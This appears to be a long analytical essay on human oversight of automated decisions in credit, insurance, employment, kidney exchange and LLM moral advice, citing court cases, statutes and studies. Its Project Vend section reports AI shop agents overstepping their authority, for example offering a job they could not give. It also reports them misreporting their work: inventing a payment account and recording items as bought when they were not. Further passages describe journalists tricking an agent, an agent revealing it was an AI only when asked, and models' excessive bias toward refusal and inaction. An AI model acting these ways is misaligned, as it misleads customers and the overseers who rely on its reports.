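However, the explanation doesn't justify counting an unpaid bill against her. In 2020 the Hague District Court considered this problem in a case about a Dutch government system for detecting fraud. The court drew on advice, quoted in *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), that predictive algorithms may accurately forecast the outcome of a court case without any assessment of its merits. According to the advice, an authority that bases its actions even partly on such a system cannot properly justify them.

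That seems too sweeping for credit. A lender wants to know whether it will be repaid, and past defaults are evidence about that, so a correlation is at least relevant. Ebrahimi Afrouzi made a similar allowance for market forecasts. But a welfare authority that accuses someone of fraud needs evidence about what she did, and the behaviour of people like her is a poor substitute.

### People who approve what the machine proposes

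Companies can avoid Article 22 if a person takes a sufficient part in each decision. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automatic system in which a human serves only as a rubber stamp. He worries that the law's special safeguards then disappear, although the system still determines the outcome, and that the human may take the blame.

His examples include the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. She is legally in charge during an emergency that may be over before she can act. EU border guards have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, which is hardly enough time to evaluate an algorithm's tip. Facebook's outsourced moderators had a few seconds for each post. Hurried approval is also a problem in health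 insurance and military targeting.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation: the human reviewer has too little time; she has too few qualifications; she has too much liability; she has too little support; she has to adapt to a system that should have been designed to serve her; she lacks relevant information; or she lacks the authority to change the result or hardly ever does so. These signs go further than the EU regulators' guidance he quotes, which requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture". Under that guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the available data.

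In the SCHUFA case, the bank's employee could not have checked whether the score gave too much weight to an old debt, because SCHUFA kept the weights secret. Even with plenty of time, a degree in finance and full authority to lend, the employee would have had only the score to review.

Courts have begun to examine whether human involvement is more than a formality. Biber reports that in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal classified several practices at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, including the calculation of fraud scores, as automated decisions. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivation of drivers' accounts, but it did not convince the court that their role was much more than symbolic.

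### Evidence on automation bias

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that better wording would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. He also argued that the policies give agencies an excuse to adopt flawed systems. He thinks an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

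More recent experiments give his first claim some support. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from a language model. The others saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

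The training evidently didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice. But the comparison probably exaggerates the harm the errors did, because the first group had correct answers available for the same three cases. A third group without any recommendations would have shown how much of the gap came from bad advice rather than the lack of good advice.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. The candidates who differed by race were equally qualified, so accepting any single recommendation would have looked reasonable, and the bias became visible only across many choices. An employee who reviews loan applications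 one at a time would have the same difficulty noticing bias, however conscientious she was.

The design of the task also affects how well people check a system's output. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring some participants to correct each mistake they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because disagreeing then meant extra work. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Many organisations require a written justification for overriding a system but none for accepting its output, and this experiment suggests that such a rule encourages staff to agree because agreeing is less work.

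*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, in which participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This comparison is a stricter test of automation bias because it measures whether people defer to machines in particular. The result is only mildly reassuring for OQ, because an employee who defers to any confident adviser is still not reviewing her score.

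### When review works

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide at least one good example of people catching a machine's mistakes in their ordinary work. They decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, with help from a risk score. A technical fault, which nobody had told them about, caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

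This suggests a reply to Green. Review can work if the reviewer has enough time, the authority to say no, and information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. The organisation also needs a record of her overrides, or it won't know whether the other conditions are having any effect.

But the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well someone reviews decisions. Suppose a lender's software processes 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. The table compares three imaginary reviewers.

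| Reviewer | Overrides | Overrides that correct an error | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides 50 at random | 50 | About 2.5 | About 95 |
| Checks carefully | 50 | 40 | 20 |

The second and third reviewers disagree with the software equally often, so Wagner's last sign doesn't distinguish them, even though one nearly doubles the number of mistakes and the other removes more than half. If the software made only five mistakes in 1,000, even a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99.5% of the time and might look like a rubber stamp.

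So the record has to show whether the overrides were right, which is difficult in lending. If a reviewer overturns a refusal, the bank eventually learns whether the customer repays, but if she upholds it, the bank can't find out whether the customer would have repaid. The bank could occasionally add test files with a known mistake, such as another person's debt, and count how many the reviewers catch. This would show whether they are reading the files, though not whether they are good at predicting repayment.

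Green could fairly answer that few organisations will pay for all this, because careful review takes up much of the time that automation saves, as Vos pointed out about judges. That is a reason to test each arrangement before relying on it, as Green also recommends, but the Allegheny result counts against the view that human oversight is hopeless. Where a lender can't afford proper review, it would be more honest to call the decision automated and give the applicant the safeguards that apply to automated decisions.

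### The law in late 2026

The UK has moved in roughly that direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, much as the CJEU considered how strongly the bank drew on the score. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so UK courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it.

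The Act removes the ban on most significant automated decisions. Companies can make them on nearly any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. They have to tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. If a machine refuses an applicant, a person therefore intervenes only if she asks. The contract exception in Article 22 already had much the same effect in the EU, so the practical change may be smaller than it sounds. It will probably matter most for people who don't know they can ask or lack the confidence to.

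In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own changes in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. They would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions and would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards through its approach to necessity. The concern is understandable, because a human could make almost any lending decision, if more slowly. If that no longer counted against automation, the necessity requirement would do little to restrict lenders.

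Member state governments seem to have been unconvinced by the Commission's plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be missing from an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present" in that draft. The Council agreed its formal position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes changes to the rules on sensitive data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22.

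That position isn't law. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament had adopted its own position. The Commission's version of Article 22 could still return in those talks. Until the EU changes the text, a bank that nearly always follows a credit score can't make the score advisory by having an employee sign the refusal.

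## Companies that let software run a shop, refuse care or dismiss staff

Hardly anyone thinks a person has to set the price of a can of cola, but many people object when companies use software to help decide whether insurance will pay for another week in a nursing home or whether an employee keeps her job. A company could hand all three business decisions to the same kind of system, so the objections must depend on something other than the technology.

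### A shop run by a language model

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had a version of Anthropic's language model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, reordered goods and answered customers' messages. People restocked the shop, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the model.

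Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Its biggest loss came from selling tungsten cubes, which staff had begun ordering as a joke, for less than it had paid. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would stop offering discount codes, then brought them back within days.

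Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The model could now see what each item had cost, and Anthropic instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had made several changes at once, and its staff had begun to tire of haggling, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

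Anthropic also added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also made arithmetic mistakes, such as putting the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Anthropic points out that the manager and the shopkeeper were the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. A reviewer of this kind adds little, much as a bank employee can't check a credit score without any other information about the applicant.

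Most of the early losses came from errors in calculation or record-keeping, which cost data and checklists could prevent. The errors of judgement were mostly about whom to believe and what to concede. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted on a name for the AI manager. Claudius believed him and eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the real chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered her a job as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay, $10 an hour, was below California's minimum wage. Both models also agreed to fix a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. That mistake seems more forgivable, since few human shopkeepers would have known about the law.

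The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* concludes from Andon Labs' experiments that "the commerce gets better and the discernment does not". In a later test of another Andon Labs agent, the record-keeping was worse than the judgement, which suggests a less tidy pattern. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick the agent while it bought supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms, and a forged letter from the hotel did not persuade it. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before.

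### Who decides what a mistake costs

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb proposed a general division of labour. Machines predict, using available information to estimate something unknown, and people supply judgement by working out how much each possible outcome is worth. The economists argue that as the cost of prediction falls, judgement becomes more valuable because people have more predictions to act on.

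The Irn-Bru offer is an easy case because both outcomes are sums of money and the same business gains or loses. If *p* is the probability that the customer pays, a business that buys the cans gains $85 with probability *p* and loses $15 otherwise. The purchase is worthwhile when 85*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 15%. The model only had to predict whether a person who had just offered $100 was more than 15% likely to pay.

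Suppose another week in a nursing home costs an insurer $3,000, and software estimates the probability that a patient still needs it. Someone has to put a dollar value on the harm of wrongly ending her care. The insurer should pay if that value, multiplied by the probability, exceeds $3,000.

| Value placed on the harm of wrongly ending care | Pay if the probability of need is above |
|---|---|
| $4,000 | 75% |
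| $6,000 | 50% |
| $30,000 | 10% |

If the software gives a probability of 40%, the patient gets her week of care only in the last row. The insurer would still have to choose which row to use even if the prediction were more accurate. Whoever programs a cut-off of 50% has valued the harm at twice the cost of the care, perhaps without noticing.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept that people can build their judgement into a system in advance, or that a machine can learn to predict it from enough examples of what people chose. The division between human and machine then depends on where the values came from rather than on who acts at the time. Project Vend is a harder case because nobody running the shop chose the trade-off the model made. The shop was meant to make money, but the model kept giving up money to please customers, and Anthropic suspects that this came from training it to be helpful.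 People designed that training, so they arguably still supplied the judgement, but they weren't thinking about a shop's prices when they did.

So the division is good advice about who should set a system's values, but a poor guide to who has set them in practice. The shop's owner could see the resulting losses in the accounts, whereas an insurer's accounts would show a wrongful refusal as a saving.

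### Cigna's batches of refusals

In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, on a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. The software compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match on Cigna's list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it in a batch with others without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

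Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for routine tests. It also said that it reviewed these claims after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The timing matters because Cigna can refund a patient who paid for her own blood test. But most patients have to ask for the refund, and ProPublica reported an internal estimate that only about 5% would appeal denials of one type of test.

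If Cigna is right that PxDx was not AI, the case resembles Robodebt, where simple software also harmed many people. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument about correlations would not apply to a list that people wrote. The doctors' signatures are the more obvious problem, since nobody can form a medical opinion in 1.2 seconds.

Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed. They relied on the wording of their insurance plans, under which a medical director would decide whether care was necessary.

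### nH Predict and the 90% figure

The case against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns care that patients still needed. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient leaving hospital would need nursing-home care, by comparing her with earlier patients. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT, a health news outlet, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast. If that is accurate, staff could hardly use their own judgement, whatever their formal role.

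The family of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg at 91, were among those who sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They say that the company stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, and that they paid for his care themselves until he died the year after his injury. The complaint alleges that the nH Predict software has an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of its refusals that were overturned when patients appealed. It also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

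These two figures don't establish an error rate. Out of 100,000 refusals, 200 patients would appeal and about 180 would win. Nobody would reconsider the other 99,800. Some of those patients may have had equally strong cases but been too ill to appeal, while others may not have appealed because they had recovered. High success rates on appeal are also common. KFF, a health policy organisation, examined refusals to authorise care in advance, with or without an algorithm, across Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public insurance for older people. It found that about 83% of appeals in 2022 succeeded at least partly. This suggests that wrongful refusals are a wider problem than one tool, though it doesn't excuse UnitedHealth.

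UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care but does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with the families' account, but several things changed in those years, so the rise alone does not show that the tool caused it.

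In February 2025 the federal judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families proceed with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, since UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case then moved to discovery, in which the parties must disclose evidence. Neither this ruling nor the one against Cigna found that the company had done what the plaintiffs alleged. Both cases also depend on what the insurer promised its customers, so an insurer that openly promised only an algorithm's decision would have a better defence against this particular complaint.

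### What California requires of a medical reviewer

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that. The reviewer must consider the recommendation of the patient's doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software to approve requests automatically.

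This asymmetry makes sense, because a wrongful refusal can keep a patient from recovering, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money. The law also gives the reviewer something to compare with the software's answer, which is one of the conditions for effective review. It sets no minimum review time, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would struggle to show that she had considered the patient's medical history.

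The law covers state-regulated health plans but generally not Medicare Advantage, so patients in Lokken's position have to rely on federal rules. Medicare's administrators told insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending cover. A newer Californian law, AB 1979, applies a similar principle to treatment. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that it bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

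### The shop manager who forgot her own rule

Andon Labs later gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna hired the staff, sometimes after one phone call of five to 15 minutes, and sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when an applicant asked. In August 2026 the company announced that Luna had fired one of the staff. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's claim that, to its knowledge, this was the first time "an AI boss has fired a human employee".

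The Next Web's account makes the claim look exaggerated. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had given her warnings and extra training, but had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. People at Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company, which formally employed the worker, reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

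Luna wrote the rule and made the recommendation, but people raised the question, approved the answer and had the legal power to act on it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. This is one case from a company that profits from attention to such experiments, so it is only weak evidence against the assumption that a machine manager must be harsher than a human one.

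### California's two attempts at a law

California's legislature first tried to regulate automated dismissal in 2025 with Senate Bill 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, protected independent contractors, and usually required notice before an employer used the software. In *Veto Request*, a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, state senator Choi (2025) objected that the bill regulated low-risk software even where a person was involved in the decision. Newsom vetoed the bill that October. According to HR Dive, he said it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools".

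Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind the bill, then introduced a narrower one, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Under the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, an employer's duties from 1 July 2027 will depend on how far it relies on the software. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law as stronger than it is, saying it bans employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

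| Reliance on the software | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Solely | The law forbids this for discipline and dismissal |
| Primarily | Have a person corroborate the decision, tell the employee in writing, and describe the data about her if she asks |
| As a lesser factor | None of the duties in the row above |

If the reviewer cannot corroborate the software's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. On paper, this gives the reviewer a veto over the output, though the employer could still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

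The weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate the software's output with the same data that produced it, instead of using personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work. If a faulty clock records an employee as late, a manager who checks the same clock records will confirm the mistake and seem to have complied with the law. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an employee whom software flags for chronic absence when she is on protected leave. The reviewer would discover the leave by reading her file, but the statute does not require the reviewer to read it, or anyone to hear the employee's explanation before firing her. SB 1120 is stricter on this point because it requires the reviewer to consider what the patient's own doctor recommended.

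The law doesn't define "primarily" either, but it makes evasion harder by shifting the burden of proof. Once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that an employer used such a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The first half of that provision refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation" decision and the second half to a "disciplinary or termination" decision. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier drafts covered deactivation, the usual term for cutting off an app worker's account, so the word is probably a leftover. An employer's lawyer might still argue from the wording that the burden does not shift when someone is fired.

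Those drafts would also have let workers sue for damages. The final version leaves enforcement to the Commissioner and prosecutors, with a penalty of $500 per violation. It protects only employees. California generally treats ride-hailing drivers as contractors, so it probably leaves most of them out, even though software manages them more closely than it manages most office staff.

If the law had applied to Andon Labs in August, the company could probably have complied easily by having someone check the 17 late arrivals against the shop's records and send the employee a notice. It would not have had to find out whether she had a good reason for being late, though that would have mattered more to her.

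### How the three kinds of decision differ

Petersson told Fortune that AI could already replace people in a vending business, and might do so at a company like Walmart in two years and in health care in five. Lichtenberg attributes these estimates to regulation and physical unpredictability. The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases suggest that other factors matter at least as much.

| | Prices and stock | Refusing medical cover | Dismissal |
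|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company undo a mistake? | Usually, with a refund or a new price | It can repay money but not lost weeks of therapy | Partly, by giving the job back |
| Who bears the loss? | Mostly the owner | The patient and her family | Mostly the employee |
| Did the person affected agree? | Yes, to each purchase | To a policy, before she fell ill | To the job, but rarely to the software |
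| Do people dispute the criterion? | Rarely, if it is profit | Often, if it is medical necessity | Often, if it is "a good fit" |

The second row probably explains the most. Anthropic corrected its shopkeeper because the company was losing its own money on tungsten cubes. An insurer that wrongly refuses care keeps the money, and learns of the mistake only if the patient appeals. An employer is in between, because it loses a good worker when it fires the wrong person but may never find out that she was good. Competition can therefore improve automated pricing without much help from the law, while someone outside the company has to look for errors in automated refusals.

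Decisions within each class differ in how much judgement they need. A shop that raises the price of bottled water after an earthquake takes advantage of customers who have little choice, and California limits such increases by law. In staffing, it is easier to establish whether someone was late for 17 of 23 shifts than whether she is a good colleague. Someone who holds the gradual view would want to automate the first question but not the second, even though either may lead to dismissal.

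The union leader Lorena Gonzalez made a stronger claim in support of SB 947. In a press release from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, she called for a workplace where no human is "fired by AI" and appealed to "the dignity of work". If dignity requires a human decision, the software's accuracy should make no difference, and the statute makes no exception for accurate software. But the statute does let a union waive the whole law in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. It also lets an employer rely mainly on the software, provided that somebody checks.

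## Moral judgement: kidney exchange and advice from language models

A patient who needs a kidney may have a brother who is willing to donate but whose blood type is incompatible with hers. In a kidney exchange, her brother can give a kidney to a stranger, and the stranger's wife can give one to her. Nobody can check every way of matching hundreds of patients with hundreds of donors, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use software to find these swaps. Once a swap can involve three or more pairs, finding the best matching is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Somebody still has to tell the software which matchings are better than others.

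In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to learn from the public how a kidney exchange should prioritise patients. They suggest that people might leave a moral decision to a computer because it must be made in a split second, or because it is too small to bother a person with, such as which advertisement to show. In kidney exchange, the reason is that the moral choice is hard to separate from a calculation that people can't do. Most exchanges already give some possible transplants more weight than others, often using an opaque formula that a committee devised ad hoc.

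### Twenty-eight choices between two patients

The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, what a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and what it ought to ignore. Eighty named age as a factor to consider and ten as one to ignore. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Having dependants came fourth (18 to 5), and the researchers kept only the top three.

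They then gave each characteristic two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This made eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each pair should receive a single kidney, which produced 8,092 choices.

To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. Each profile *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the model predicts how often people will prefer it to profile *j*:

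*P*(*i* preferred to *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

Only the ratios between weights matter, so the top profile can have a weight of 1. In the paper's illustration, 100 people compare each pair among three patients. They choose A over B 63 times, A over C 72 times and B over C 58 times. The best-fitting weights are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The fit is not exact because two adjustable weights have to account for three results.

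The real survey gave these weights:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

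### How the weights break a tie

The software first finds the largest number of transplants it can arrange. It uses the weights only to choose among the matchings that reach this number.

Suppose Ann has blood type A and a donor with type B, while Bill and Carl both have type B and donors with type A. Ann can swap with Bill or with Carl, but not with both, so there will be two transplants either way. All three are healthy. Ann is 30 and rarely drank, Bill is 30 and drank heavily, and Carl is 70 and rarely drank. Matching Ann with Bill scores 1 + 0.103 = 1.103 and matching her with Carl scores 1 + 0.070 = 1.070, so Bill gets the kidney from Ann's donor.

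The model predicts that 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%, of people would choose Bill over Carl, but the software selects Bill every time this tie arises. A lottery that gave Bill a 60% chance would reflect the survey at least as faithfully, and would give Carl a 40% chance. The survey doesn't show which method the exchange should use, because it asked people whom they would choose, not what to do when they disagree. Leaving out the weights wouldn't create a fair lottery, because the winner would then depend on technical details of the software.

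The weights measure how far people agree, not how much each patient matters. If two patients have weights of 1 and 0.236, about 81% of people would choose the first, but saving her isn't necessarily four times as important. Freedman and colleagues saw this problem and tried another set of weights, which kept the order but made the gaps tiny and equal (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on). The simulated results barely changed. Breaking these ties mostly requires only a ranking, so they could largely avoid the problem of a common scale that Cox raised about normative uncertainty.

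The software prioritises the number of patients saved over their weights. If it had to balance the two, a ranking of patients would not be enough. Suppose Ann could swap with one patient whose weight is 1, or join a three-way swap with two patients who each have a weight of 0.003. The single patient's weight is far greater than the other two combined, but the software arranges the three-way swap because it saves one more person. The researchers imposed this rule themselves, since nobody in the survey had compared one patient with two.

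They then ran 20 simulations of five years of an exchange. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the weights. Without the weights, the rate was much the same for every profile, but with them the top profile was matched nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The weights therefore had a large effect on who received a kidney, even though they were used only to break ties. Almost all of the effect fell on pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

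### The moral choices people still made

People chose which characteristics could count, but the researchers also shaped the list. They sorted the answers into categories, decided where to cut the list, and had mentioned age as an example in their instructions, which probably helps explain why so many people named it. They left out race, which most participants thought was unacceptable to consider, but acknowledge that subtler biases could remain. For instance, a penalty for heavy drinking will fall hardest on whichever groups drink most.

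The participants were online workers, not patients, donors or surgeons, and nobody told them the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission. They penalised heavy drinking more than cancer, perhaps because they blamed the drinkers. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which they say would need to involve all these groups and give them expert advice. But they doubt that medical training helps much with questions such as how much having young children should count in a patient's favour.

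It is easy to miss that combining people's views is itself a decision. An early program called MedEthEx avoided it by learning from a single medical ethicist, who rated how strongly each possible response to a case engaged four moral duties and then said which response was right. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out, the program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. To learn from 289 people who disagreed, the kidney study had to merge their views into one ranking. Its survey asked for a choice in every pair, so someone who thought that a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old had equal claims could not say so.

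If Carl asked why he lost, the exchange could tell him that younger patients come first when the number of transplants is equal. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts "there is a rule" as a sufficient answer. But if Carl asked why age should count, the survey wouldn't help, because it recorded people's choices and not their reasons. Whoever adopted the weights would have to give a reason and defend it. Susienka would probably still object that nobody had considered Carl in particular, but it is hard to see how anyone could have done so without giving up the search that found his possible match.

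### Advice that people rate highly

The kidney study used only three patient characteristics and eight patient profiles. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for illegally giving medicine to poor patients has no list of relevant characteristics, and the answer may depend on details she doesn't think to mention. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of advice by asking people what they think of it.

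In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair. For the other passages, the researchers picked the best work of 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and how much they agreed with them, but not on compassion.

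The preference for the computer's passages was consistent but modest. The overall median score was −1.4 on a scale from −10 (preferring the computer's passage in every pair) to +10 (preferring the student's in every pair). Only seven participants guessed that a computer was involved before they were told. After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, the median participant correctly identified it in seven pairs out of ten. GPT-4's passages were a little longer, and about 70% of participants cited length or word choice as a clue.

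Undergraduates are not a demanding comparison, and few people need advice on cases as clear as armed robbery. In 2025 the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues set a higher standard by comparing GPT-4o with a newspaper's ethics columnist. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, Dolan (2025) quotes the psychologist Maximilian Maier on the finding that people rated the models' advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. Maier added that the higher ratings don't make the advice any sounder.

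Such ratings also depend on who people think wrote the advice. *A moral Turing test* (2026), which used older GPT-3.5 models, found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whoever wrote them. So we can't infer from a high rating in a blind test how people would respond to the same advice if they knew it came from a chatbot.

### The same dilemma with the default reversed

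Maier had reason to be cautious, because he and his colleagues had found that models' advice could change with the wording of the question. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Some dilemmas, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good. In the others, a moral rule conflicted with the best overall result.

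The models were more altruistic than the people. They also showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would have equal or better results. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

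A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no". If someone asked whether to leave a meeting to help her roommate, and then whether to stay in the meeting, a model might answer "no" to both. A third, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. In that experiment, rewording the question moved people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

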